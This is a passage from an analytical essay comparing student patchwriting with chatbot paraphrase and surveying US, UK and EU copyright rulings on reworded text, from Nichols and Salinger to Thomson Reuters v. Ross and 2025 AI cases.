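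Patchwriting doesn't always leave long runs of matching words. Nelms reprints a passage about mental imagery from a survey that Roig designed, along with a patchwritten version. The two share no run longer than three words ("is to ask"). Nelms still counts the version as unacceptable because the writer replaced the words and kept the structure. A filter for long repeated runs would miss it.

The paraphrases that teachers accept are often close to the source. Nelms's example of a good one restates three sentences by a sociologist about professional wrestling, making the same three points in the same order, at about 70% of the length, with a citation. The paraphrase of the pier passage does much the same, and most composition teachers would accept it if the student named the newspaper. They test whether the student can express an idea independently of the source's language. The test isn't meant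 to measure how much of the source's substance the student took, because a paraphrase of one passage normally supports the student's own argument. If a whole paper consisted of such paraphrases, each could pass, but the student would have contributed very little.

So a close paraphrase can pass a composition teacher's test of wording and still not be original. Whether it wrongs anyone depends on whether the writer presents the substance as their own.

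### Whether the excuse of learning covers a model

Howard excuses a student's patchwriting because the student gains from it. Rewording helps the student work through a difficult text, and the student should need to do less of it in the next paper. A developer might make a similar argument for a model, which also learns to write by imitating other people's sentences.

The comparison works best for a model in training, when its predictions are practice and no reader relies on them. But Howard never extended the excuse to the paper a student hands in, and a chatbot's answer to a user is much more like that paper than like a draft. The model also learns nothing from writing the answer, because its parameters don't change while it answers. If the company later trains on the conversation, the model may improve, or it may become more likely to reword the next article in the same way.

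What the training rewards also matters. ParaPO, for instance, rewards a model for rewriting a whole memorized passage with the same meaning. Such a rewrite would be a stage on a student's way to summary, but it is the goal of the model's training, and the model would get no additional credit for leaving out detail or reorganizing the points. In her advice to teachers, Howard describes aiming for this kind of rewrite as a mistake to train students out of, and she says "How else can I say this?" is the wrong question for a student to ask.

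Jamieson and Howard discuss an article by Cassandra Sachar, who has students run their drafts through Turnitin, the plagiarism checker, and rewrite what it highlights. Sachar goes on to teach paraphrase and summary, so her method involves more than removing matches. But a student who stops once the highlighting disappears has learned to avoid matches and may understand the source no better than before. Jamieson and Howard also quote the computer scientist Debora Weber-Wulff, who reports that universities and journals set acceptable levels of overlapping text. A conference on research integrity used a threshold of 30%. A developer who trains a model until its matches with the source fall below a limit is relying on much the same test.

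Models don't stop paraphrasing closely merely by becoming more capable, so the developer has to train them for something else. In CopyBench, GPT-4 copied plot events more often than GPT-3.5 did. The developer could still argue that close paraphrase is a temporary problem, and CopyBench offers some support for this, since instruction tuning made one model copy plot events much less often.

Howard's policy begins by doubting that anyone ever writes entirely original material. She surveys scholars who regard the solitary author as a fairly recent invention, and she recounts Keith Miller's argument that Martin Luther King Jr. worked in a preaching tradition that treated words as shared property. She still kept the ban on patchwriting in students' final drafts and the duty to acknowledge sources, because American academic readers expect both. Her doubts about originality suggest a more radical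 defense of a model that rewords the pier investigation, since perhaps it is only doing openly what everyone does. But a newspaper reader who takes the reworded investigation for fresh reporting has an expectation similar to those academic readers'. King's listeners may have had a different one, which is a good reason to judge borrowing by what its audience understands instead of excusing it everywhere.

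The excuse also doesn't apply to a student who has a chatbot do the rewording. All the benefits Nelms lists come from struggling with the passage, which the student skips by pasting it into a chatbot. The chatbot's paraphrase may be better than anything the student could have written, without the awkward synonyms that would have shown a teacher that the student needed help. Under Howard's policy, the teacher would then have gone over the reading with the student.

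Composition scholars are still working out what to do about this. The Council's page of *WPA Position Statements and Resolutions* now includes generative AI among the domains of first-year writing, but it still carries the 2003 statement on plagiarism. That statement deals with students who don't yet know how to credit a source, so it is an awkward fit for a student who names the newspaper correctly but had software write the paragraph. *Forging a Middle Path* (2026), a post on a composition blog, discusses a 1999 essay by Howard on plagiarism alongside AI and gatekeeping. Gatekeeping is a reasonable worry, because teachers who can no longer see patchwriting may start to suspect fluent prose instead, and they may suspect it most in students they didn't expect to write fluently.

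### Reading the signs in fluent text

The teacher's inference depends on summary being harder than patchwriting. A student who could easily have summarized the pier story in one sentence would have had less reason to go through it replacing words. But the writer may now be a chatbot, and a current chatbot can write all three versions of the pier passage in a few seconds, so it is no longer safe to assume that the writer found summary harder.

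Lack of skill probably explains a first-year student's patchwriting and partly excuses it. The same close paraphrase is harder to excuse when it comes from a model that can summarize, because lack of skill is unlikely to be the cause. The user may have asked for every detail, the developer may have trained the model to restate texts in full, or a filter may have blocked the original words. In each case, someone could have arranged for a shorter answer that ordered the points differently.

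A fluent summary has also become weaker evidence of a student's understanding, because students no longer have to write summaries themselves. Even before that, Jamieson thought teachers were too ready to take apparent summaries as proof that students had engaged with their sources. Clumsy patchwriting still suggests that someone struggled with a text, but its absence doesn't show that anyone understood it.

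Howard's remedy for patchwriting also depends on people forgetting a text's wording faster than its meaning. She tells students to read the source several times, take notes, wait half an hour, and write a summary with the book closed. Jamieson cites a small study by Mary Lynch Kennedy in which fluent readers set their sources aside before writing, while weaker readers kept going back to them for sentences. A chatbot that has fetched an article has the full text available while it writes its answer. Taking the article away would be closer to writing with the book closed, unless the model had memorized the article in training.

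The comparison of structure carries over best to language models, because it concerns the relation between two texts and doesn't require any view about what a model understands. If an answer has one sentence for each of the source's sentences, in the same order and with the same details, the source supplied the organization. Researchers could check this by giving a model the pier investigation with its paragraphs shuffled and seeing whether the order of the answer changes to match. If it did, the model would be following the article's arrangement, and if the answer kept the same sensible order every time, the arrangement would depend less on the article. The test would work better on an argument or an analysis than on a simple news story, where chronology would confuse the result.

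Roig found that professors patchwrote when the text was difficult and unfamiliar, which suggests another experiment. Researchers could ask a model to summarize both easy and hard texts. If it stayed closer to the source's sentences on the harder texts, its patchwriting would be a sign of difficulty, much like a student's. If difficulty made no difference, the closeness would more likely come from the instructions or the training.

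The Council's 2003 statement advises a suspicious teacher to ask for the student's notes, summaries and drafts, and to have the student explain how the research led to the paper. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a record of the pages it retrieved before answering. That record could show that an answer with five links came almost entirely from one page, but it couldn't show what the model had drawn from its training.

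## When reworded text infringes copyright

A record showing that a chatbot reworded a newspaper article would prove copying, but not infringement. In an American copyright case, the newspaper would also have to show that the answer took protected expression, the part of a work that copyright covers, as opposed to its facts and ideas. Protected expression includes more than wording. Lawyers call it non-literal copying when someone takes a plot, a structure or a developed character without repeating the words, and courts were ruling on it long before software could reword text.

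Litman (2015), in *Silent Similarity*, finds that the central question in many of the early cases was how a work made entirely of pictures could infringe one made entirely of words. The judges could hardly have relied on matching words to answer it. The law doesn't require a match because, as Hand (1930) explained in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures Corporation*, a plagiarist could "escape by immaterial variations" if copyright covered only the literal text.

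Nichols and the other leading cases on paraphrase come from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Its rulings bind Judge Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI cases.

### The steps of a claim

The plaintiff must own a copyright in original expression. Expression is original if its author came up with it and showed a little creativity, so almost any newspaper article qualifies.

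The plaintiff must then prove actual copying, unless the defendant admits it. The plaintiff can do this by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works share features that suggest copying (Walker, 1998, *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.*). A rival reporter who never read the pier investigation hasn't copied it, however similar the two stories are.

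The court next sets aside everything that anyone may use:

- **Facts.** The harbor board's eleven years of silence are a fact, even if one reporter spent months establishing it.
- **Ideas.** Anyone may write about officials who hide a danger.
- **Stock elements.** Kaufman (1980), in *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, describes these as incidents, characters or settings that a topic practically requires, such as a German beer hall in a story about a German airship's crew. Lawyers call them *scènes à faire*.
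- **Expression that merges with its idea.** There are only a few ways to write "The ferry leaves at noon." If copyright covered that sentence, its owner would more or less own the departure time.

The last step is to decide whether what remains of the two works is substantially similar, which in US law means that the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. The usual test is whether an ordinary observer would overlook the differences and conclude that one work came from the other. An ordinary observer might be responding to shared facts, so for works that mix protected and unprotected material, the Second Circuit imagines a "more discerning" observer who ignores the unprotected material. The court explains both tests in *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc*, a 1999 ruling on news abstracts (full text on Go Syfert's page on a case-law website).

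A defendant who loses at every step can still argue fair use.

### Where an idea begins

Nichols concerned two comedies. In the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, a Jewish merchant's son secretly marries an Irish Catholic. Both fathers are religious zealots and reject the couple, until a Christmas visit to their twin grandchildren reconciles them. In the film *The Cohens and The Kellys*, where religion plays no part, a Jewish family and an Irish family feud in a poor part of New York and their children marry. The fathers make peace when the Jewish father learns that a fortune he has come into belongs to the Irish father and goes to hand it over.

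Hand observed that anyone can describe a play in increasingly general terms by leaving out more of its incidents. At some point, the description no longer contains the playwright's expression, only an idea that others may use. Lawyers call this the abstractions test, but Hand thought that nobody had ever been able to fix that point and that nobody ever could.

The pier story produces a series of this kind. The most detailed level includes the eleven years, the contractor, the two coats of paint and the summer ferries. The middle level is a port authority that hides a failing pier, and the most general is officials who conceal a danger for the sake of revenue. If the story were a novel, another novelist could safely use the most general level and probably the middle one, but would risk infringement by taking many events from the most detailed level. In a news report, even the most detailed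 level consists of facts, so copyright covers only how the reporter selected, arranged and expressed them.

The two comedies shared a quarrel between a Jewish and an Irish father, their children's marriage, the birth of grandchildren and a reconciliation. Hand held that this plot was too general to protect and that the characters were too thinly drawn. He wrote that if *Twelfth Night* were under copyright, a close imitation of Malvolio might infringe, but another vain steward who fell in love with his mistress would not.

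The playwright had submitted an elaborate chart of the characters' emotions in both works. Hand found it useless because words such as "love" and "anger" covered feelings with different causes in each story. A score for overall similarity of meaning could mislead a court in a similar way. A list of particular events, like the ones in CopyBench, would be closer to what Hand compared.

### Filtering

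Hand's series helps a court see what kind of thing the defendant took, but it isn't a procedure. The Second Circuit supplied one for software in *Computer Associates Int'l, Inc. v. Altai* (1992). A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai brought code that made up about 30% of OSCAR 3.4, a new Altai program. When Computer Associates sued, Altai had other programmers write replacements for the copied parts without seeing the copied code. Altai had to pay $364,444 for OSCAR 3.4, but the court held that the rewritten version, OSCAR 3.5, did not infringe.

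To compare the programs, the court first broke the original into levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose. At each level, it set aside the parts needed for efficiency, because there may be few other efficient ways to do the same thing. It also set aside parts needed to meet outside requirements, such as compatibility with other software, and anything already in the public domain. It then compared what was left with Altai's program.

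Altai did more than reword the copied code. The new programmers knew what the code had to do but worked without the copied version, much as Howard had students write summaries with the book closed.

If a judge filters out every fact and common phrase from a news article, nothing may be left to compare, even though the reporter made original choices about what to include and how to arrange it. Kaufman warned that courts could "lose sight of the forest for the trees" and miss the wholesale taking of an author's expression. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court confirmed that the selection and arrangement of facts can be original, though it found that an alphabetical telephone directory did not qualify.

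### A biographer removes the quotations

Proofs of Ian Hamilton's biography of J. D. Salinger quoted extensively from Salinger's unpublished letters. In 1986, after Salinger objected, Hamilton replaced much of the quotation with close paraphrase, which is roughly what ParaPO trains a model to do. A little more than 200 quoted words remained. The trial judge, Pierre Leval, found only about 30 instances of copying a word, a phrase or an image, and refused to stop publication.

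In *Salinger v. Random House, Inc* (Newman, 1987), the appeals court reversed the decision and held that a biographer uses protected expression whether he quotes it or only paraphrases it. Salinger had written in a letter that the presidential candidate Wendell Willkie looked like a man who "makes his wife keep a scrapbook for him". The biographer, Hamilton, wrote that Willkie was the sort who "makes his wife keep an album of his press cuttings". In another letter, Salinger imagined the elderly Charlie Chaplin at home, swinging a body part around his head "like a dead rat". Hamilton kept the whole scene and changed the rat to "a lifeless rodent".

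A lawyer asked Hamilton why the book didn't simply report that Salinger thought Willkie vain. Hamilton answered that this would have been "pedestrian". He was free to report every fact in the letters, but Newman responded that biographers may have to put up with pedestrian sentences, because a letter writer's copyright protects the vividness of the writing.

The amount Hamilton took also mattered. Newman calculated that he had quoted or closely paraphrased at least a third of each of 17 letters and at least a tenth of each of 42. Material from the letters appeared on about 40% of the book's pages.

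Leval apparently accepted that a paraphrase could infringe, although Newman suspected that he had counted only the quotations. The Second Circuit's *Salinger v. Random House, Inc* (1987), a later ruling on a request to rehear the case, describes Leval's own copy of the passages, marked in five colors, including one for infringing paraphrases. He and Newman apparently disagreed about how many of the paraphrases infringed. Even experienced judges comparing the same letters and paraphrases can differ about where expression begins.

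The ruling is less secure on fair use. Newman gave great weight to the fact that the letters were unpublished, and in 1992 Congress amended the statute to make clear that this alone doesn't rule out fair use. A similar book might have a stronger fair use defense today. But Newman's point that paraphrase counts as use doesn't depend on whether the letters were published.

In *Wright v. Warner Books* (1991), the same court ruled for the biographer Margaret Walker. Richard Wright's widow had sued over Walker's biography of the novelist, which drew on his unpublished letters and journals. Walker quoted little from them, and her paraphrases mostly reported facts in the kind of plain language that Hamilton had wanted to avoid.

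### Abstracts of research and news

Salinger's letters were full of inventive comparisons, so a dispute over stock research is a closer legal parallel to the pier investigation. H. C. Wainwright & Co., a brokerage, sent clients analysts' reports on about 275 companies. One report could run to 40 pages and take several months to prepare, according to Mishler (1977) in *Wainwright Securities, Inc. v. Wall St. Transcript Corp*. The *Wall Street Transcript*, a weekly newspaper, printed abstracts of the reports and advertised that subscribers could read 1,000 pages of research in half an hour.

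The appeals court upheld the trial judge's order for the newspaper to stop. It said that nobody can own the news, but that copyright covers an author's analysis, choice of words and emphasis, along with "the way he structures his material and marshals facts". Later courts have often quoted this passage in cases about paraphrase.

The abstracts are weaker support for it than one might expect. The trial court's opinion, *HC Wainwright & Co. v. Wall St. Transcript Corp* (Lasker, 1976), prints several beside the original reports, and many are near-verbatim. One pair shares a run of 24 words. Some passages are paraphrased. For example, one abstract lists three steps that a trucking company's managers needed to take, in the same order as the report but with "emphasis" changed to "stress". But Kaufman later cited the case as an example of verbatim reproduction.

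The 1999 case is much better evidence about paraphrase, because the source and the copy were in different languages. Comline, a business data company, had its staff write English abstracts of Japanese news articles, spending about 36 minutes on each. It published about 17,000 abstracts in 1997, about a third of them from newspapers published by Nihon Keizai Shimbun (Nikkei). Nikkei sued over 22 of the abstracts. Comline admitted working from the articles but said it had taken only facts.

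The judges compared each abstract with its article and found that 20 infringed. These followed their articles sentence by sentence, in order, and only occasionally merged or split sentences or moved a fact. On average, an abstract used about two thirds of the protected material. An English abstract shares almost no words with a Japanese article, so a search for matching text would have found nothing.

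The case shows that taking a reporter's arrangement along with the facts can be unlawful even when the two texts share no run of words. It doesn't establish that every close paraphrase of a news story infringes, because a literal translation follows the source's sentences more closely than most paraphrases do, and translations have long needed the copyright owner's permission.

The court found that two of the abstracts did not infringe. One reported nearly all the facts in its article but in a different order, with new sentences and phrasing. The court held that this abstract took no protected expression. The other followed its article closely but covered only the first of six paragraphs, about a fifth of the material. The judges said this was a close call and that they weren't creating a rule that copying 20% never infringes.

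Comline also argued that its 20 infringing abstracts were trivial beside the 17,000 it had published. The court answered by quoting Hand's 1936 statement that a plagiarist can't excuse the wrong by showing how much of his work "he did not pirate". By that reasoning, OpenAI could not excuse the 24 conversations it counted by pointing out that they came from a set of 20 million, although the low rate could still help its fair use argument.

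### Theories about real events

Historians get even less protection than reporters. In 1962 A. A. Hoehling published a book on the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that exploded in New Jersey in 1937. After studying the official inquiries and interviewing survivors, Hoehling concluded that a crew member, Eric Spehl, had probably planted a bomb to please an anti-Nazi girlfriend. Michael Mooney's 1972 book also blamed Spehl, and Universal made a film from it. Mooney admitted taking some details from Hoehling's book.

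Hoehling lost without a trial. The judges assumed that Mooney and Universal had copied from him and that the works were similar, but found that copyright protected none of the material they had taken. The sabotage theory was an interpretation of history, so anyone could use it, even if Hoehling had thought of it first. Anyone could also use the facts he had uncovered, such as Spehl's birthplace and the monkeys that crew members had smuggled aboard another airship. Kaufman reasoned that writers would avoid historical subjects if they had to fear a lawsuit over every theory, and that making each historian repeat the last one's research would waste effort.

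Later writers may use the facts in an earlier account "whether correct or incorrect", according to a passage that Kaufman quotes. So if a chatbot repeated a newspaper's error, the error would be evidence of copying but wouldn't make the copying unlawful.

Kaufman's opinion also quotes Hand's 1919 statement that there can be no copyright in the order or selection of facts. That statement is hard to reconcile with the ruling against Comline, and it has been too broad since *Feist*, in which the Supreme Court expressly allowed protection for original selection and arrangement. The outcome in Hoehling's case would probably be the same, because Mooney and Universal told the story differently than he did. Mooney built his book around a contrast between nature and technology, and the film added fictional passengers and an intelligence officer who joins the plot.

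### Facts that someone made up

The "facts" in a novel are expression because the novelist invented them, so a detailed retelling of fiction is much more likely to infringe copyright than an equally detailed retelling of news.

*Twin Peaks Productions, Inc. v. Publications International, Ltd* (Newman, 1993) dealt with an unauthorized guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*. The guide spent 46 of its 128 pages recounting the first eight episodes, with every plot twist in its original order, and reprinted at least 89 lines of dialogue. The dialogue alone was enough for infringement, but Newman had "little doubt" that retelling the plot was unlawful too.

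The publisher's fair use defense raised the question of when a summary is too detailed to be fair use. English and American judges once treated a genuine abridgment as lawful, at least if the abridger had used real judgment in condensing the work. Newman explained that the current statute instead gives authors control over abridgments. Critics can still describe a plot briefly to discuss it. In 1911 a court refused to stop a book of opera stories because its very short summaries gave only a "vague, fragmentary and superficial" idea of the plots. The *Twin Peaks* guide gave far more detail than any commentary needed.

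*The Seinfeld Aptitude Test* was a quiz book with 643 questions about the sitcom *Seinfeld*, such as what candy Kramer eats while watching an operation. Only 41 of the questions or answers contained dialogue. The questions came from 84 episodes in no particular order, and nobody could have reconstructed an episode from them. The court still found infringement and rejected fair use. Every correct answer was something the show's writers had made up, and Walker pointed out in his opinion that the book asked nothing about real matters, such as where the cast filmed the show.

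The court treated the series as a single work and added the fragments together, so it would not have helped the publisher to argue that it took only a trivial amount from any one episode.

If Hoehling's book had been a novel, the monkeys and Spehl's birthplace would have been protected in the same way. Mooney could use them because Hoehling presented them as true.

### The factors that recur

The outcomes are easier to compare side by side.

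| Source | How the copy followed it | Amount taken | Unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Abie's Irish Rose* (fiction) | Same general theme, different events | Very little | No |
| Wainwright's reports (analysis) | Same conclusions, often in the same sentences | A small share of long reports | Yes |
| Hoehling's history (fact) | Same theory and many of the facts, told differently | The main theory | No |
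| Salinger's letters (personal writing) | Same images and sequence in new words | At least a tenth of 42 letters | Yes |
| Wright's letters and journals (personal writing) | Plain reports of facts, with short quotations | Little | No |
| *Twin Peaks* (fiction) | Every plot twist in order, with some dialogue | Eight episodes retold in 46 pages | Yes |
| *Seinfeld* (fiction) | Separate details, out of order | 643 details from 84 episodes | Yes |
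| 20 Nikkei articles (news) | Sentence by sentence, in order | About two thirds on average | Yes |
| One Nikkei article (news) | Facts rearranged in new sentences | Nearly all the facts | No |
| One Nikkei article (news) | Closely, but only the first paragraph | About a fifth | No, narrowly |

How much sequence and detail matter depends on whether the source is fact or fiction. Sequence was decisive for news, where Comline could take nearly every fact if it rearranged them, but not if it kept Nikkei's order. For fiction, the quiz book infringed without following any sequence. Detail matters more for fiction, because a more detailed retelling of a novel takes more of what the novelist owns, while adding facts to a retelling of the news may take nothing protected.

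Length relative to the source matters, but less predictably. Taking a fifth of a Nikkei article was narrowly acceptable, but taking a smaller share of some Wainwright reports was not, probably because the Wainwright abstracts concentrated on the analysts' conclusions and often kept their wording. In the Comline case, the court said that substantial copying requires taking more of a work that mixes facts with expression than of a wholly original one.

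These ten outcomes aren't a random sample, and judges don't add up the factors by any formula. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country word their tests differently. But the pattern is clear enough to show how a court might treat the pier investigation.

The three-sentence pier passage in the previous section goes from the divers' discovery of rot to the board's shelving of their report, and then to the insurer's threat that forced repairs. The paraphrase there kept that order. Here is a version that rearranges the events:

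"An insurer's threat to cancel coverage got the east pier repaired. The harbor board already had a divers' report of rotten pilings, written after a winter storm, but had shelved it and was telling passengers the landing was safe."

Three sentences are probably too few for either version to infringe. But if a chatbot reworded a whole article in each of these ways, the version that kept the order would resemble Comline's 20 unlawful abstracts, and the rearranged version would resemble the lawful one that used nearly all the facts. The rearranged version shares a run of four words with the source, while the ordered paraphrase shares a run of only two, so a test based on matching words would wrongly rank the rearranged version as the greater legal risk.

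One weakness in the newspaper's case against the ordered version would be that the newspaper's passage tells events in the order they happened, which takes little creativity. A court would be more likely to protect an arrangement that the reporter had to devise, such as opening with the insurer's letter and working back to the storm.

### Britain and the European Union

British law also separates ideas from expression. Its statute forbids copying a work or "any substantial part of it", and courts judge whether a part is substantial more by its quality than by its quantity. In *Baigent v. Random House* (2007), two co-writers of *The Holy Blood and the Holy Grail*, a speculative history, claimed that Dan Brown had taken its central theme for *The Da Vinci Code*. The English Court of Appeal ruled against them because what Brown had taken was too general, a result much like Hoehling's.

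In EU law, a part of a work is protected if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. The Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an extract of only eleven words could qualify. Short verbatim copies are therefore riskier than in the United States, and the near-verbatim version of the first pier sentence, which shares twelve consecutive words with the original, could infringe. For reworded text, the issue is whether it still contains the author's creative choices. EU law doesn't protect bare facts either, and it largely leaves the rules on adapting literary works to member states.

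### Lawful paraphrases that still do harm

Comline, like OpenAI, argued that nobody owns facts. The court agreed and found that one abstract didn't infringe, but that 20 others did because they also copied Nikkei's arrangement of the facts. A chatbot's developer could reduce the legal risk by training the model to reorganize what it reads, and for news this could remove the infringement. But a subscriber who reads the rearranged version learns the same facts, and may have no more reason to open the newspaper than if the chatbot had kept the original arrangement.

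Crediting the source also makes little difference under copyright law. The *Transcript* named Wainwright in its abstracts and still infringed. Comline's abstracts infringed even though they cited Nikkei in a reference line, although the court ruled that naming Nikkei as the source was a fair use of its trademark. The rearranged abstract would have been just as lawful without the reference line. In the Salinger case, credit even counted against the copier, because Newman thought that phrases such as "he wrote" might convince readers that they had already read Salinger's words and so discourage them from buying the letters. Credit matters somewhat more in British law, where some exceptions, including those for criticism and for much news reporting, require an acknowledgment.

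Copyright also doesn't protect the effort of finding things out. Lasker had said that the *Transcript* should do its own research and couldn't save itself time and trouble by using Wainwright's. Later rulings weakened that reasoning. Kaufman refused to protect Hoehling's research as such, and in *Feist* the Supreme Court rejected the theory that hard work alone earns a copyright.

Some companies have tried another legal claim, "hot news" misappropriation, which can protect time-sensitive facts in limited circumstances. Financial firms used it to sue a news service that reported their analysts' stock recommendations, and lost. *The 2nd Circuit Chips Away at the Hot News Misappropriation* (2011), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the court defined the claim as narrowly as it could.

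To test for disguised copying, we imagine the reworded text with the source's own words put back. The test therefore gives a different answer for copyright than for the other concerns. Comline would have infringed if it had printed Nikkei's own sentences instead of the rearranged abstract, so the rewriting removed a legal wrong. But it did not make up for any sale that Nikkei lost because a customer already had the facts.

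## How courts have judged paraphrases and summaries in AI cases

Courts have begun to apply these rules to AI. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* has gone further than any other AI case about reworded text, but in that case people did the rewording. Cases about text that chatbots reworded are at an earlier stage, and most rulings in them decide only whether a claim may go ahead.

### Headnotes turned into questions

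Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of an opinion's points of law, each linked to the passage it comes from. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. To train it, Ross needed sample questions with good and bad answers. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

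Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a company called LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, with labels showing how well each passage answered the question. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), LegalEase gave the lawyers who wrote the memos a guide that explained how to turn Westlaw headnotes into questions, but made clear that they shouldn't just copy and paste the headnotes.

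The lawyers were therefore supposed to change the headnote's wording but keep what made it useful. They often kept Westlaw's answers too. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the passages labeled "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

### Three texts side by side

A question can resemble a headnote without being copied from it, because the headnote restates an opinion that anyone may use, and the lawyer could have worked from the opinion instead. Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, therefore compared each question with both the headnote and the opinion. He treated a question that was closer to the headnote than to the opinion as strong evidence of copying from Westlaw. The comparison with the opinion controlled for similarity that came from the shared source, much as a comparison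 with a model that wasn't trained on a book can control for coincidence.

The court sealed the real questions and headnotes, so Bibas made up an example about what "original" means in copyright law. In it, the question is the headnote with "Does" added at the front and "means" changed to "mean". The question shares 13 consecutive words with the 18-word headnote, while the headnote shares at most six consecutive words with the opinion.

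If the example is typical, LegalEase's lawyers followed the instruction not to paste and still produced near-verbatim copies.

Bibas reviewed 2,830 headnotes this way. Ross's own expert had reported that the questions closely resembled these headnotes and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. For 2,243 of them, or 79%, Bibas found copying and substantial similarity so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree. He left the other 587 for trial, along with most of the 21,787 headnotes that Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing.

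Headnotes contain relatively little creative expression, so Bibas required more similarity than he would have for a novel, and he granted judgment only where the question's language "very closely tracks" the headnote. The 79% therefore doesn't estimate how often a paraphrase infringes. A lawyer could have asked, "How much creativity does copyright demand of an author who didn't copy from anyone?" That question covers the same point of law and might have trained the search engine about as well. The 2025 decision doesn't settle whether a question like that would infringe.

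### What the appeal settled

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, affirmed the decision. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. But as Montgomery-Reeves notes in the court's opinion, Ross did not dispute on appeal that LegalEase had copied the headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for what LegalEase did. The appeals judges therefore did not need to decide how far a restatement must depart from its source, so their ruling only weakly supports any general claim that paraphrase infringes.

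People, not a model, did the rewording in Ross. Ross's search engine wrote nothing of its own and only returned passages from opinions. Because the reworded text was in the training material, the case is relevant to developers who have one model paraphrase documents to train another, as ParaPO did. The ruling suggests that a court could still find copying when a developer rewrites protected text before training, if the new version follows the original closely enough. The developer could still argue fair use.

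Ross's fair use defense failed even though its customers never saw a headnote. Bibas counted this in Ross's favor when he considered how much of the work it had made available to the public. He still ruled against Ross because its use was commercial, had much the same purpose as Westlaw, and was meant to produce a substitute for it. OpenAI similarly argues that it designed its models not to display the articles they trained on. Keeping the source's words out of the product isn't a complete defense, but OpenAI may do better than Ross did because a general-purpose chatbot has many uses besides competing with newspapers.

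Bibas also noted that he was considering only non-generative AI, and the Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind Judge Stein in New York. According to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*, Ross asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn. The court refused on December 2. Ross now plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

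### Whether there was another way to put it

Some critics think the headnotes should have had no protection at all. They rely on merger, because there may be few ways to state a point of law accurately. In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen argues that the appeals court got merger wrong. *Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), which supported Ross in the appeal, argued that merger prevents copyright in individual headnotes. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that the judges spent much of June's oral argument on fair use instead.

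Westlaw's guidelines give the objection some support. Editors must state the law accurately, keep each headnote to 800 characters where possible, and generally follow the court's own language. Ten careful editors stating the same holding under those rules would probably write very similar headnotes.

Bibas rejected the merger defense in a single sentence because there are many ways to express a point of law. This is fairly convincing for the 2,243 headnotes. He chose them partly because their wording differed from the opinions, so the judge who wrote each opinion had already put the point another way. LegalEase could have worded it a third way, as the alternative question above shows.

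His reply works less well for headnotes that quote an opinion word for word. Bibas thought that even these were original, and compared the editor to a sculptor who chooses how much marble to cut away. But if the editor contributes the choice of the most important sentence, anyone who agrees with that choice can hardly express it without pointing to the same sentence. Whether merger applies then depends on what counts as the idea. A point of law can be worded in many ways, but the judgment that a particular sentence states it best may have only one practical expression.

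Bibas declined to grant judgment on any headnotes that copied opinions verbatim, so the 2025 decision didn't depend on the sculptor comparison alone. For the headnotes he ruled on, the objection to that comparison seems weaker than its supporters suggest. The objection would matter more if a later court used the comparison to protect plain statements of fact that someone had merely selected.

### Chatbot summaries of news and novels

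Three rulings from New York in 2025 considered reworded output. In each case, the AI company had asked the judge to dismiss a claim before trial. A judge deciding such a request assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, but can compare the original works with the outputs and decide whether a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar. Two well-known American rulings on training, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, did not depend on reworded output.

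In April 2025, in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news publisher, over what it called abridgments of its articles. Stein was hearing the Center's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft together with the Times's. He found that the summaries the Center gave as examples differed too much from the articles in style, length and sentence structure to be substantially similar. The newspapers' main claims over copying went ahead.

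Six months later, in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, the same judge let novelists pursue a copyright claim over ChatGPT's output. Stein thought a jury could find ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel because it retold the plot and conveyed the characters and themes. He reached the same conclusion about an outline for a sequel to another book in the series. The outline invented events but used George R. R. Martin's characters and setting.

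The sequel outline isn't a paraphrase, since it doesn't restate any part of Martin's books from beginning to end. A test like CopyBench's would probably detect the characters' names but miss most of the outline when counting events, because the events were new. Copyright in fiction can cover developed characters as well as events, so a model could infringe without retelling a story.

In November 2025, in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, Judge Colleen McMahon let a group of publishers pursue a copyright claim over news summaries produced by Cohere's AI model, which can retrieve articles before it answers. The publishers had attached 75 examples of the model's output to their complaint, and 25 of these mixed exact copying with close paraphrase. Cohere argued that the summaries took only facts, as OpenAI argues about its own summaries. McMahon thought the examples took enough of the publishers'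 expression for the claim to continue.

Stein dismissed the claim about news summaries because he decided that no reasonable jury could find those examples substantially similar. When he and McMahon let the other claims continue, they decided only that a jury could find substantial similarity. Neither judge found that a chatbot had infringed by paraphrasing or decided whether fair use would excuse the output.

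### What separates the outcomes

Stein ruled both ways on different kinds of source, so the difference isn't simply that some judges are stricter than others. A summary of a news article can pass on its main facts without taking anything the publisher owns, but a summary of *A Game of Thrones* repeats events that Martin invented.

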